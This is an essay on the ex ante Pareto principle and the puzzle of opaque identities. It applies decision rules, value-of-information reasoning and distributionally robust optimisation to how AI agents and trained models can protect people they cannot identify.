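
Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that the revision also removes the principle's support for fair lotteries. Two patients need the same medicine and there is only one dose. Half a dose does almost nothing, so it seems better for both patients to toss a coin for the whole dose. But we can call whoever will win the toss Ms Lucky and whoever will lose it Ms Unlucky. Ms Unlucky gets nothing from the toss and would get a tiny benefit from splitting the dose, so the toss is no longer better for everyone on every list. Bovens doesn't think adding two names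 should make this difference.

In *Replies to commentators*, Mahtani (2024) agrees that the revised principle settles fewer cases than we might expect, but answers that we can't go back to the old one because it is incoherent. The revised principle doesn't forbid the toss either, and a utilitarian can still recommend it. But anyone who defends the toss because it gives both patients an equal chance will need another reply to the puzzle, since Ms Unlucky never had a chance.

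### The blue ticket might have won

Kowalczyk, who used ex ante Pareto to argue for pushing the lever, is not very worried by the puzzle. He points out that logicians who study knowledge and possibility face a similar puzzle, and he expects a similar solution to work.

*Quantification and Epistemic Modality* (Ninan 2018) discusses a version with two lottery tickets, numbered 1 and 2. One is blue and the other is red. We know that the blue ticket won, but not which number it has. Whether each ticket might have won depends on how we think of the tickets. If we think of them by number, each might have won, because we don't know whether the winner was ticket 1 or ticket 2. If we think of them by colour, this is no longer true, because we know the red ticket lost.

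A common response is that "any ticket" has a definite meaning here only when the context supplies a way of identifying the tickets. Aloni, in *Knowing-who in quantified epistemic logic*, calls this a conceptual cover, a set of descriptions that picks out each thing exactly once in every possibility we are considering, much like one of Mahtani's lists. On this approach, "everyone's prospect is better" can be true in one conversation and false in another without contradiction, just as "everyone is here" can be.

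In *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025), Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend a solution and compare it to a standard one in this branch of logic. They also argue that ethics and welfare economics would lose little even if the puzzle remained unsolved.

Appealing to context can rebut the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't by itself settle what the clinic should do. The doctor who says "this is better for both of you" and the nurse who says "this will hurt one of you" may both be right, and the clinic still has to decide whether the doctor's remark is a good enough reason to treat.

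### Using real chances

Kowalczyk also suggests defining prospects by objective chances instead of the decision-maker's evidence. In *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, a summary of her 2024 book, Mahtani accepts that chances don't depend on descriptions the way degrees of belief do. *The Principal Principle and the contingent a priori* (Bradley 2024) repeats her example of a mountain with two names. The chance of a fatal avalanche on Mount Everest this summer is the same as the chance of one on Chomolungma, even if a climber who thinks they are different mountains is more worried about one of them.

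This gives the gene case a definite answer. Bradley favours a view of chance on which anything already settled has a chance of 1 or 0. One woman already lacks the gene, so her chance of losing 4 points is 1, whether we call her Ann, Bea or the non-carrier. The treatment is therefore not better for everyone. Similarly, once somebody has shuffled the suitcases, the person on the bridge has no chance of being on the track. Kowalczyk therefore says only that objective chances could support pushing in *a version* of Opaque Footbridge, which would have to be one where it is still a matter of chance who ends up where.

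Invented names cause some trouble even for chances. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two people wins a prize, and we call whoever will win "Lucky". Each person has a one-half chance of winning, yet Lucky, who is one of them, can't lose. Bradley concludes that Lucky's chance of winning is 1, but that before the toss it isn't settled whom the name refers to. Mahtani thinks there is already a truth about who will win, and that this is enough for the name to refer to that person.

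Bovens's lottery still seems defensible whether or not "Ms Unlucky" already refers to one of the patients. If it does, her chance of getting the dose is that patient's chance, which is one half. If it isn't yet settled whom the name refers to, a rule about people's prospects can reasonably leave the name out.

So this is the most promising of the answers, though it has two problems. Its line is nearly the same as Steuwer's between doomed and luckless people, so the doubts about that line apply here too. An agent also often can't tell which side of the line a case falls on. For example, a doctor who doesn't know whether a vaccine fails because of a gene or by chance can't say whether the vaccine is better for everyone.

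### Counting only people we have met

*Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights* suggests that concern for an individual requires personal acquaintance. If so, we might count only descriptions that come from contact with someone. A doctor who has met Ann and Bea would then use their names and ignore the description "the non-carrier".

But one person can know another under two names without realising it. Mahtani (2024), in *Names that contain multitudes*, imagines that she sees her colleague Dr Brown most days and plays chess online in the evenings with someone called Nerdslayer. She owes Dr Brown some marking by the morning and is in the middle of a good game with Nerdslayer. She expects Dr Brown to benefit if she stops playing and Nerdslayer to benefit if she carries on, but they are the same man. If playing chess online counts as acquaintance, she is acquainted with him under both names, so acquaintance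 can't settle which name she should use.

It would also be odd for everyone's prospects to depend on whom the decision-maker happens to know. Mahtani rejects a related proposal, to use the list of people about whom the decision-maker has the most information. Learning a trivial fact about one person could then change which policies are acceptable. And ex ante Pareto was supposed to protect everyone, including people to whom nobody in charge feels connected. If an AI system is acquainted with no one, choosing the list by acquaintance leaves it with no list.

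### Account numbers, postcodes and risk groups

One can readily infer that the same puzzle applies to databases. A machine picks people out by designators in its records, such as an account, a row in a table, a postcode or a risk group, so whoever designs the records partly decides whose loss the machine can detect.

Suppose a clinic's scheduling system proposes to text appointment reminders instead of phoning patients. The change would make each patient with a mobile phone 1 point better off and each patient without one 5 points worse off. Of the clinic's 1,000 patients, 100 have no mobile phone, and 60 of those live in one district, where the clinic has 200 patients.

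| What each record contains | What the system expects for each patient |
|---|---|
| Patient number only | +0.4 for all 1,000 |
| Number and postcode | −0.8 for the 200 in that district, +0.7 for the other 800 |
| Number and phone ownership | −5 for 100 patients, +1 for the other 900 |

The total is +400 however the patients are described. But if the records contain only patient numbers, the system can correctly report that, on the evidence it has, the change improves every patient's prospects. If a designer adds a column for phone ownership, that report becomes false.

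Adding the column differs slightly from Mahtani's puzzle because it gives the system new evidence about patient 417. Her puzzle arises when the system has survey results showing that a hundred patients have no phone but can't match the answers to patient numbers. It can then calculate that every patient stands to gain when identified by number, but that every patient identified as having no phone loses. The agent with the forty old folders is in the same position. Identified by folder number, each owner has a one in forty chance of losing a month's work, but "the owner of the live folder" is certain to lose it.

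Removing names for privacy can have a similar effect. Suppose everybody knows that a programme will give Ann 10 points and take 4 from Bea. A privacy tool then replaces their names with random numbers and discards the key. Each numbered patient now has an expected gain of 3 points, so a system given only the numbers can conclude that the programme is better for everyone. Bovens discusses the same move with surnames and says that it can't be right. Removing names is still often a good idea, but an improvement that appears only once they are gone shouldn't count in a programme's favour.

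Mahtani's advice to policymakers is more modest than her revised principle. She wants them to ask how they are designating people, whether they could do so differently, and whether that would change the decision. Before a software agent reports that a change is better for everyone, it could follow this advice by also calculating what "whoever comes off worst" can expect. In the clinic, that figure is −5. The agent needs no names to calculate it, and some learning methods protect badly affected groups without group labels. But the agent needs data showing that some patients have no phone. If nobody has asked patients whether they have one, the change will look like an improvement for everyone until those without phones start missing appointments.

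## Which decision rules could an AI system follow?

Suppose 100 people share a server, and the software agent managing it has to free some disk space today. Option Safe moves everybody's files to slower storage, and each user loses one hour of work. Option Fast deletes temporary files, and one user loses 60 hours of work. The agent can't tell which user that will be, and on its evidence each is equally likely. Assume that all the users start equally well off and that losing 60 hours is exactly 60 times as bad for a person as losing one.

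The agent could choose the option with the greatest expected total welfare. Users lose 100 hours in total under Safe and 60 under Fast, so this rule favours Fast. Ex ante Pareto also favours Fast, because each user's expected loss is one hour under Safe and 60/100 = 0.6 of an hour under Fast. But ex ante Pareto does not rank the options when one improves some people's prospects and worsens other people's. In those cases, the agent could choose the option whose worst individual prospect is least bad. This rule would favour Fast here too.

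Other rules depend on how people end up. The agent could minimise the largest loss that anyone actually suffers, which favours Safe. Or it could add up everyone's losses but give larger ones extra weight, an approach called ex post prioritarianism. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) defines it as ranking options by the expected sum of *g*(*u*), where *u* is a person's final welfare and *g* is a function that rises more and more slowly, so a gain to someone worse off matters more. When everyone starts at the same level, squaring the losses has this effect.

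In the table, *L*ᵢ is the loss to user *i*, Σ adds up the users' losses, max takes the largest, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

| Rule | What the agent keeps as small as possible | Safe | Fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest expected total welfare | E[Σ *L*ᵢ] | 100 | 60 | Fast |
| Ex ante Pareto | E[*L*ᵢ] for every user at once | 1 | 0.6 | Fast |
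| Smallest worst prospect | max E[*L*ᵢ] | 1 | 0.6 | Fast |
| Smallest worst actual loss | E[max *L*ᵢ] | 1 | 60 | Safe |
| Extra weight for larger losses | E[Σ *L*ᵢ²] | 100 | 3,600 | Safe |

The second and third rules assume that the agent lists the users by account. They need this kind of assumption because ex ante Pareto is not completely defined until someone chooses how to describe people, as *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* points out.

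Squaring is stronger than necessary, since raising each loss to any power above about 1.12 would favour Safe. The order of the steps matters more than the exact power. If the agent calculates each user's expected loss before squaring, Safe still scores 100 but Fast scores only 100 × 0.6² = 36, so the agent chooses Fast.

### The reasons behind each rule

To calculate the expected total, an agent discounts each agent-neutral reason by its probability and adds up the results, as Jill did for Bea and Cal. Perspectivists can use this rule, and so can objectivists who want to minimise expected wrongness. Choosing the smallest worst prospect suits ex ante contractualists. Rules about actual losses base each person's claim on the facts. Somebody will lose 60 hours, and under these rules that person's claim counts at its full size. The agent uses probabilities only because it doesn't know what the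 facts are.

Agent-relative reasons make no difference here. If loyalty gives the manager's hours a weight of *w*, and the manager is one of the 100 users, the weighted total of hours lost is 99 + *w* under Safe and an expected 0.6 × (99 + *w*) under Fast. Fast therefore has the lower expected total however loyal the agent is. Similarly, a parent whose child is equally likely to be on either boat should go to the one with more people.

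Ex post contractualists need to adjust the fourth rule, because they compare complaints rather than losses. In *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, Rüger's (2020) rule is to choose an option if the expected strongest complaint against it is no stronger than the expected strongest complaint against the alternative. The user who loses 60 hours under Fast would have lost one under Safe, so that user's complaint against Fast has a strength of 59. Nobody's complaint against Safe is stronger than 1, so the rule selects Safe.

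The rules respond differently to the size of the group. With the same losses and *n* users, the expected total and the worst prospect both favour Fast once *n* is above 60. With squared losses, the agent switches to Fast above 3,600 users. If only the worst actual loss counts, it never switches, and an agent on a server with a million users would waste a million hours to spare one person 60. People who think a million viewers' annoyance can't outweigh Jones's electric shocks may accept this last rule for agony and death, but it is much harder to accept for lost work, where 60 hours isn't so different in kind from one.

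Refusing to add up harms across people can also go wrong when lives are at stake, as in the choice between Ted and 800 New Yorkers. In another version of Francis's case, you know everybody's name. You can either protect eight million New Yorkers from a one in 10,000 chance that they all die, or save a hundred Texans who will otherwise certainly die. An agent that looks for the worst prospect saves the Texans, although helping the New Yorkers saves 800 lives on average. An agent that uses Rüger's rule does the same, because the rule compares the strongest complaint on each side and multiplies a New Yorker's complaint against death by one in 10,000. Francis thinks both agents are mistaken, and anonymity can't explain the mistake because you know who everybody is.

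### Why Harsanyi adds

The best-known argument for the expected total comes from the economist John Harsanyi. His *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) combined ex ante Pareto with expected utility theory, on which the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof using an example with two people and fruit, and the main step works equally well with files.

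Suppose a coin toss will decide what happens to Ann's and Ben's files. Under one plan, both lose their files if the coin lands heads and neither does if it lands tails. Under the other, only Ann loses hers on heads and only Ben loses his on tails. Each of them has an even chance of a loss under either plan. The plans are therefore equally good for each person, and by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. If *B* stands for how bad an outcome is, expected utility theory gives:

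½*B*(both lose) + ½*B*(neither loses) = ½*B*(only Ann loses) + ½*B*(only Ben loses)

If neither loses, nothing bad happens, so that term is zero. Both losses together are therefore exactly as bad as the two separate losses added up.

This alone would allow the agent to square each loss before adding. Ex ante Pareto rules that out, because if a gamble affects only Ann, the agent must rank it by how good it is for Ann, and by assumption 60 hours is only 60 times as bad for her as one. A further principle, that it doesn't matter which person has which level of welfare, gives everyone the same weight.

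Amartya Sen objected that the numbers in Harsanyi's theorem come from how people rank gambles and may not measure their well-being. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the theorem is compatible with giving priority to the worse off, provided that people should be cautious in the same way about risks to themselves. This matters a great deal for an agent that counts hours. Suppose that losing 60 hours would ruin somebody's thesis, so each user would rather give up one hour for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of losing 60. Then Safe gives every user the better prospect, and Harsanyi's premises support it. People who buy insurance for more than its expected value evidently also think large losses are worse than a simple count suggests. The agent should therefore find out whether hours are a good measure of how bad the loss would be before anyone argues about whether the unknown victim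 deserves special concern.

Anyone who accepts the numbers and still wants to give extra weight to large losses has to give up one of Harsanyi's two premises. Ranking options by squared prospects keeps ex ante Pareto but gives up expected utility theory for society as a whole. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, illustrates the problem with an example in which climate change will either benefit the extreme latitudes and hurt the low ones or do the reverse, making the world far more unequal either way. If nobody's expected welfare falls, a rule based only on people's prospects treats the change as harmless, even though whoever uses the rule knows for certain that it will count the result as a disaster once the uncertainty is resolved.

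### Deciding as you would with full information

Ranking options by squared losses gives up ex ante Pareto instead. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue that we should sometimes give it up. Ex ante Pareto does influence policy. They report that in 2009 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because the expected costs to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits, although screening would have caught some cancers that led to early deaths.

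In their main example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind without treatment, and a stranger, Teresa, can give them both one of two medicines. With the first, both children will have considerably impaired vision, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. With the second, one child will keep full sight and the other will have a severe impairment, worth 0.65, and each child has an even chance of either outcome. The second medicine is worth 0.825 to each child in expectation, so ex ante Pareto favours it.

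Teresa is an egalitarian. If she knew that Bill would have the severe impairment, she would choose the first medicine for his sake, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume she would be right. If she knew it would be Adam, she would choose the first medicine for Adam's sake. She can therefore work out what she would choose with full information, even though she doesn't have it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve call it a requirement of rationality to rank two options now the way you know you would rightly rank them in every possible state of the world.

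On the server, any one of the 100 users might be the one who loses 60 hours. If the agent should choose Safe on learning that the victim is user 1, and likewise for every other user, it should choose Safe without knowing who the victim is. The principle leaves open whether Safe is right for a known victim. A utilitarian would choose Fast in all 100 cases, and so may choose it without knowing the victim. But an agent can't consistently choose Fast while the victim is unknown and Safe once the victim is identified. The smallest-worst-prospect rule requires that switch, because identifying the victim raises that user's expected loss from 0.6 hours to 60.

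Unlike the objectivism that gets Jill into trouble, the principle compares two particular options at a time. With full information, Jill would prefer drug B to the safe drug if B were the cure, and the safe drug if B were the poison. Her ranking depends on facts she doesn't have, so the principle doesn't rank the two drugs and she can choose the safe one. A perspectivist could accept the principle without changing any of the earlier verdicts.

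One might object that the principle ignores the fairness of giving everybody the same chance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that, if such chances matter, we should count them as part of what happens to people. A user who loses 60 hours after running the same risk as everyone else has suffered less unfairness than one whom the agent singled out. Someone who thinks this makes up for the extra loss may choose Fast without violating the principle, because they would still approve of the choice after seeing the result. How strongly the principle counts against Fast therefore depends on how much one thinks an equal chance is worth to those who lose. I doubt that many people who had lost 60 hours would put much value on having had a chance of losing nothing.

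The users' own wishes are harder to set aside. They are adults, and if they are rational and have only the agent's evidence, they may all vote for Fast. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that respecting people's autonomy means deferring to them about choices they have a right to make, and the right to decide who gets Teresa's medicines is Teresa's. This reply is weaker on a server, where the users' own work is at stake. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also leave out cases where the decision-maker harms people rather than helping them less. And they allow that someone whom each person has engaged to look after their expected interests may have good reason to do what they all prefer. An agent working for all 100 users could therefore defend Fast on that ground, but an agent working only for the manager could not.

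### When everybody's losses come together

Suppose a third option, Joint, has a 99 per cent chance of doing no harm and a 1 per cent chance of making every user lose 60 hours. Each user's expected loss is 0.6 hours, the same as with Fast. The expected total loss is also the same, as is the expected sum of squared losses, which is 0.01 × 100 × 3,600 = 3,600. An agent that ranks options by the expected sum of squared losses will therefore prefer Safe to Joint.

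Fleurbaey finds this hard to justify. Under Joint, everyone ends up equally well off, so a dislike of inequality gives no reason to be more cautious than the users would be for themselves. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle gives no guidance either, since with full information the agent would choose Joint in the 99 harmless cases and Safe in the other one.

His solution is to replace each possible outcome with an equal one that is just as good, and only then to average over the possibilities. If *φ* is the function that gives priority to the worse off and there are *n* people, the equal level that is as good as an unequal outcome is:

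*φ*⁻¹((1/*n*) Σ *φ*(*u*ᵢ))

With squared losses, the equal loss that would be as bad for the group is the square root of the average squared loss. Under Fast, one person always loses 60 hours and the other 99 lose nothing, which is as bad as everyone losing √(3,600/100) = 6 hours. Safe costs everyone one hour, so it beats Fast. Under Joint, the equal loss is 60 hours in one case out of a hundred and zero otherwise. That averages 0.6 hours, so Joint beats Safe.

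I find those verdicts more sensible than the ones from simply adding squares, though they treat a whole department losing its work as no worse than its members' separate losses. If nobody would be left to help the others catch up, the agent should count that as a further loss to each of them. Fleurbaey admits that his formula also has a practical drawback, because the weight it gives one person's loss can depend on how well off people are who aren't affected by the choice, including, in the worst case, people who have already died. A software agent can't be expected to know that.

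Adler and colleagues study another rule that is especially protective of people who end up badly off. It sets a threshold for having enough and looks first at how far people are likely to fall below it, using everyone else's welfare only to break ties. Suppose that any user who loses more than 30 hours falls below the threshold. The rule chooses Safe because Safe keeps everybody above it. But the rule would still choose Safe if Safe cost every user 29 hours and Fast had only a one in a million chance of pushing anyone below the threshold. Nearly any action on a real server has some tiny chance of doing that, so an agent following this rule would base its decisions almost entirely on comparing tiny chances.

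### When the agent doesn't know how many

So far the agent has known that Fast will hurt exactly one user. Suppose it can tell from its logs only that Fast will hurt between one and three users, each of whom would still lose 60 hours. Under Fast, users would then lose between 60 and 180 hours in total, and each user's expected loss would be between 0.6 and 1.8 hours. Under Safe, each user would still lose one hour.

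If the agent can assign probabilities to the three possible numbers of victims, it can compare expected totals as before. Fast has the better expected total as long as the average number of victims is below 100/60, or about 1.67. With a 60 per cent chance of one victim, 30 per cent of two and 10 per cent of three, the average is 1.5 and Fast has an expected loss of 90 hours.

Sometimes there is no good basis for such figures. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, give a rule for people who have a whole set of probability distributions in mind and dislike not knowing which is right. Such a person works out an option's expected value under every distribution in the set *C*, takes the lowest, and chooses the option for which that figure is highest:

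maximise, over the options, the minimum over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*]

Fast's worst case is three victims for certain, which costs 180 hours, so the agent chooses Safe.

This rule is less extreme than maximin, which compares options only by their worst possible outcomes. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, call maximin absurd and point out that the worst possible outcome is often the same whatever you do. If the worst outcome under both Safe and Fast is a fire that destroys the server, maximin treats the two options as equally good. An agent that follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule still weights the harm from the fire by its small probability.

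But their rule is only as reasonable as the set of probabilities. If the agent doesn't rule out that Fast will hit all 100 users, the worst case becomes 6,000 hours, and a nervous designer could widen the set further until the agent refused almost anything new. A compromise is to give the worst case a weight of *α* and the best case a weight of 1 − *α*. With the original set, Fast then counts as 60 + 120*α* hours, and the agent switches to Safe once *α* is more than a third. Nobody has a principled way of choosing *α*, so it is usually better to narrow the range by looking at more logs.

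### Is it worth finding out who it is?

Suppose there is again exactly one victim, and the agent can identify the victim before doing anything else. Doing so takes 20 hours of work in total, or 0.2 hours per user.

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves the decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to AI agents that can ask their users questions. If *b* stands for the agent's present beliefs, the value of acting now is the expected utility of the best available act:

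*V*(*b*) = max over acts *a* of E[*U*(*a*)], given *b*

Each possible answer *y* to a question would change the agent's beliefs to *b*ᵧ. The value of the question is the average value of acting after the answer, less the value of acting now:

VoI = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*)

The agent should ask only if this exceeds the cost of asking.

If the agent can save the victim's data after locating it, it can copy the data and then use Fast without hurting anybody. Looking first uses 20 hours but reduces the expected loss from 60 hours to zero. It is also the best option under every rule in the first table, because the total is 20 hours, no user loses or expects to lose more than 0.2 hours, and the sum of squares is only 4.

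If nothing can be done for the victim, the effect of looking depends on the rule. An agent that maximises expected total welfare would use Fast whatever name came up, so looking would only raise the total loss to 80 hours. An agent that squares losses would choose Safe whether or not it looked, so it would also gain nothing by looking. An agent that judges options by the worst prospect would favour Fast at first, but switch to Safe after finding that one user faced a loss of 60 hours. The total loss would then be 20 + 100 = 120 hours, or 1.2 hours per user, twice what each could have expected had the agent never looked. If the agent can foresee this, it has a reason not to look, as the person with the lever does in Kowalczyk's Case Two.

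In practice an agent seldom knows beforehand whether it will be able to help. If *r* is the chance that it can, each rule has a point at which looking becomes worthwhile:

| Rule | Choice without looking | Choice after looking if it can't help | Looks first if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest expected total welfare | Fast | Fast | 33 per cent |
| Smallest worst prospect | Fast | Safe | 60 per cent |
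| Smallest worst actual loss | Safe | Safe | 20 per cent |
| Extra weight for larger losses | Safe | Safe | 31 per cent |

So the rule that protects people once the agent has identified them gives the agent the least incentive to identify anyone. This fault seems to me more serious in an AI system than in a person, because a system running on thousands of servers could repeat the same convenient failure to look.

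If an agent maximizes the expected total, free information never makes its decision worse on average, because the agent can ignore it. Fleurbaey calls this a very basic principle of decision theory, and adds the condition that getting the information must not change which actions are available. That condition fails if the disk fills up while the agent is searching.

It also matters who does the searching. If one administrator had to do all 20 hours, the squared loss would be 400, and an agent that gives extra weight to large losses would go back to Safe. A volunteer also loses those hours in a sense that someone whose job is to search the logs does not.

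### The price of being identified

Dong and colleagues count only one drawback of asking, the time and effort the user spends replying. Identifying an affected party can also harm people who never take part in the conversation. To find the owner of one folder, the agent might have to read the access logs of all 100 users, which could reveal who works at night, who has been off sick and who is quietly preparing to leave.

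Suppose each user minds the loss of privacy as much as losing *v* hours of work. Finding the victim and saving the data is then as bad as losing 20 + 100*v* hours. This is better than Fast only if *v* is below 0.4, or 24 minutes, and better than Safe only if it is below 0.8. Ninety-nine of the 100 users would lose privacy even though they were never going to lose anything otherwise. The agent can't restore their privacy afterwards, though it can often make up for lost time. If it keeps a record that links names to activity, someone may later steal or misuse that record.

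An agent can often protect someone without learning who they are. For example, it can copy folder 17 knowing only the folder's number. It could also message all 100 users and ask anyone who still needs an old folder to mark it. If reading the message takes a minute, the users spend less than two hours in total, and the process reveals nothing about those who ignore it. Users on leave will miss the message, so an unmarked folder is only weak evidence that nobody needs it.

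Some decisions do depend on the person. The agent may need to know whether someone has a deadline tomorrow or consents to the loss. It has a reason to connect the folder with a name only in such cases, and it can stop looking once it has the answer.

### Asking first, or taking a step that it can undo

Many AI agents ask a question only when their confidence falls below a fixed level. On the server, an agent that asks only when it is less than 90 per cent sure might check the accounts one at a time and never ask, because for each user it is 99 per cent sure that Fast won't hurt that user. Calculating the value of information takes account of what is at stake as well as how likely it is. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, Dong and colleagues found that their method equalled or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

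Their measure of success is how well an action fits what the user wants. If the manager doesn't care what happens to Ann, a question that would save her work has no value by that measure, however little effort it takes. A designer who wants the agent to ask on Ann's behalf has to include her loss in *U*. It also matters whom the agent asks. The manager can tell it what the space is for and may have a copy of the missing list, but the manager's permission doesn't reduce Ann's loss.

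A question is also less useful if it comes too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats stopping mid-task as a value-of-information problem and cites older research on how long people take to recover from a badly timed interruption. The last useful time for the server agent to ask is just before it deletes the files, since no answer will bring them back.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that compares asking first with acting and possibly being corrected afterwards. Earlier work on clarifying questions had neglected learning from such corrections. The agent completed more tasks than the alternatives while asking fewer questions.

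Suppose the agent uses Fast but keeps a backup for a week. Storage takes 10 hours in total, spread evenly among the 100 people, and the victim spends five hours recovering the lost work. The total loss is 15 hours, which is less than with Fast, Safe or looking first. The victim loses 5.1 hours, so an agent that gives extra weight to large losses by squaring them would prefer looking first, where the squares sum to 4, to the backup, where they sum to 27. It would still prefer the backup to Fast or Safe. An agent that considers only the worst actual loss would prefer Safe to the backup, even though 100 people would each lose an hour to save one person about four hours.

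The backup works only if the victim notices in time. The person who gave an instruction will usually see the result and can correct it, but here the manager won't notice that Ann's folder has gone, and Ann may be away. If the chance that she notices within the week is *h*, the expected total is 10 + 5*h* + 60(1 − *h*), or 70 − 55*h*, hours. This is less than the 60 hours for Fast if *h* is above 18 per cent, but less than the 20 hours for looking first only if *h* is above 91 per cent. So making a backup is nearly always better than just deleting the files, but it is better than looking first only when the people affected are very likely to notice in time. The agent can make that more likely by keeping the copy until the end of the longest usual absence and leaving a note where the folder used to be.

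## How can a machine be built to protect people it cannot identify?

The agent choosing between Safe and Fast could follow a decision rule because somebody had listed its options and the losses each would cause. Most AI systems have no such list. Their developers train them to improve a single score, so any protection for people the system can't identify has to be part of that score. Some methods change how the score adds up losses across people, so that a badly served group counts for more even if nobody knows who is in it. Others lower the score when the system leaves the world less useful to whoever comes next.

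### Training for the worst-off share

Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error. A speech recogniser trained this way can do very well overall but badly on a minority accent, because few of the recordings come from people who have it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, point out that the problem can worsen over time, because people whom the system misunderstands stop using it and the next version is trained on even fewer of them. The developer often can't check each group's results, because an online service rarely has data on its users' backgrounds and the developer may not know which groups to look for.

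The simplest remedy is for the developer to minimise the average loss among the share *a* of people with the largest losses. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk. No group that makes up at least that share of the population can have a higher average loss, so lowering it limits the average loss of every group that large, even if nobody knows who belongs to it.

On the 100-user server, the worst-off share *a* of users loses an average of 0.6/*a* hours under Fast, provided that the share contains at least one user, and one hour under Safe. The agent therefore chooses Safe whenever *a* is below 0.6. If *a* is 1, the agent maximises expected total welfare, and if *a* is 1/100, it minimises the worst actual loss. Values in between give rules that lie between those two.

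As with squaring, the agent must apply the formula to what people will actually lose. If it applies the formula to each account's expected loss instead, it will choose Fast again. Pooling the losses from many occasions causes a different problem, because a large pooled dataset looks the same under Fast as under Joint, where everybody's losses happen together. Fleurbaey thinks we should judge the two differently.

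Hashimoto and colleagues use a more elaborate objective from the same family, which goes by the name of distributionally robust optimisation. If θ stands for the model's adjustable settings and ℓ(θ; *Z*) for its loss on an example *Z*, the developer chooses θ to minimise:

max over *Q* near *P* of E_*Q*[ℓ(θ; *Z*)]

*P* is the original data, in which every person counts once. *Q* is a reweighted version in which some people count more and others less. *Q* is close enough to *P* if the average squared change in people's weights is at most (1/α − 1)², where α is the smallest share of the population that a protected group may have. If α is 0.2, this limit is 16. A group that makes up a fifth of the population would fill the whole dataset if each member counted five times and everyone else zero times. No weight would change by more than 4, so the average squared change couldn't exceed 16. The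 maximum average loss across all allowed versions of *Q* is therefore at least that group's own average loss, and the same is true for every other group of that size.

The developer can avoid searching through the reweightings by picking a threshold η and training the model to minimise the average of [ℓ(θ; *Z*) − η]₊², where the plus sign means that a loss below the threshold counts as zero. The developer then repeats this with different thresholds to find the one that gives the lowest bound. People whom the model already serves well add nothing to the average, and everyone else's excess loss is squared, much as in the rule that gives extra weight to larger losses.

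The bound can be very loose. Under Fast, a group of 20 users that includes the victim loses an average of 60/20 = 3 hours per person. With α at 0.2, the objective gives 24.5 hours, because the victim alone counts for about 41 per cent of the total. An agent using it would choose Safe unless α were above about 0.94, so the looseness happens to benefit Ann. The bound is tight only when people in the same group suffer similar losses.

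### What happened in the tests

Hashimoto and colleagues first simulated a classifier serving two groups that started at the same size. Members left in proportion to the classifier's mistakes. Under ordinary training, random fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, the model drifted towards the other, and on most runs accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With the robust objective, accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent. Even when the minority made up only 1 per cent of users, the model was right about them 75 per cent of the time.

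Their second test used an autocomplete system trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. Paid participants retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the system's help, rated it out of five and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers fed 1,000 participants' answers into a simulation of repeated retraining. For the African-American English group, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 and the proportion who would keep using the system rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for the Standard-American English group. The researchers assigned the dialects, so the participants stood in for people who write that way themselves.

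Hashimoto and colleagues present the method as an application of the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, under which we should make the worst-off group as well off as possible. They accept that the standard criticisms of Rawls also apply to the method and consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, criminality or admissions.

For unidentified victims, the method's most serious limitation is that it protects groups rather than individuals. Suppose a million people share the server, one of them loses 60 hours under Fast, and *a* is 1 per cent. The worst-off share contains 10,000 people, who lose an average of 0.006 hours each, so the agent chooses Fast. Someone who isn't in the data, such as Ann's co-author in another city, has no effect on the choice at any value of *a*. The formula also gives a loss the same size whether the system took something that belonged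 to the person or merely served them badly, and any theory of rights needs that distinction.

### When a mistake in the data looks like a victim

Suppose a faulty log records that a test script lost 60 hours of work. The entry looks just like a real victim's, so a method that concentrates on large losses, such as distributionally robust optimisation, will give priority to protecting the script. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that this method performed rather poorly and was very unstable on large real datasets. They traced this partly to outliers, which are data points that are far from the rest and may be wrong. Keeping the model from fitting likely outliers improved both accuracy and stability in their experiments.

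A later paper, *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), argues that the remedy is not guaranteed to settle on a solution and can fail at a task as basic as estimating an average. *Contextures* (2025), a thesis that covers the same remedy, raises doubts about whether robust training methods in general do better on new data.

This weakness is particularly bad for someone like Ann. On the 100-user server, a filter that discarded the largest 1 per cent of losses would discard only the victim's. The size of a loss cannot show whether it is real, so the agent would need other evidence, such as whether a human account had ever opened the files.

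Group labels would help, and a common variant called Group DRO uses them. However, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that Group DRO requires a label for every training and validation example, which developers often don't have. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of methods that work with missing labels, adds that improving results for the worst-off doesn't necessarily narrow the gaps between groups.

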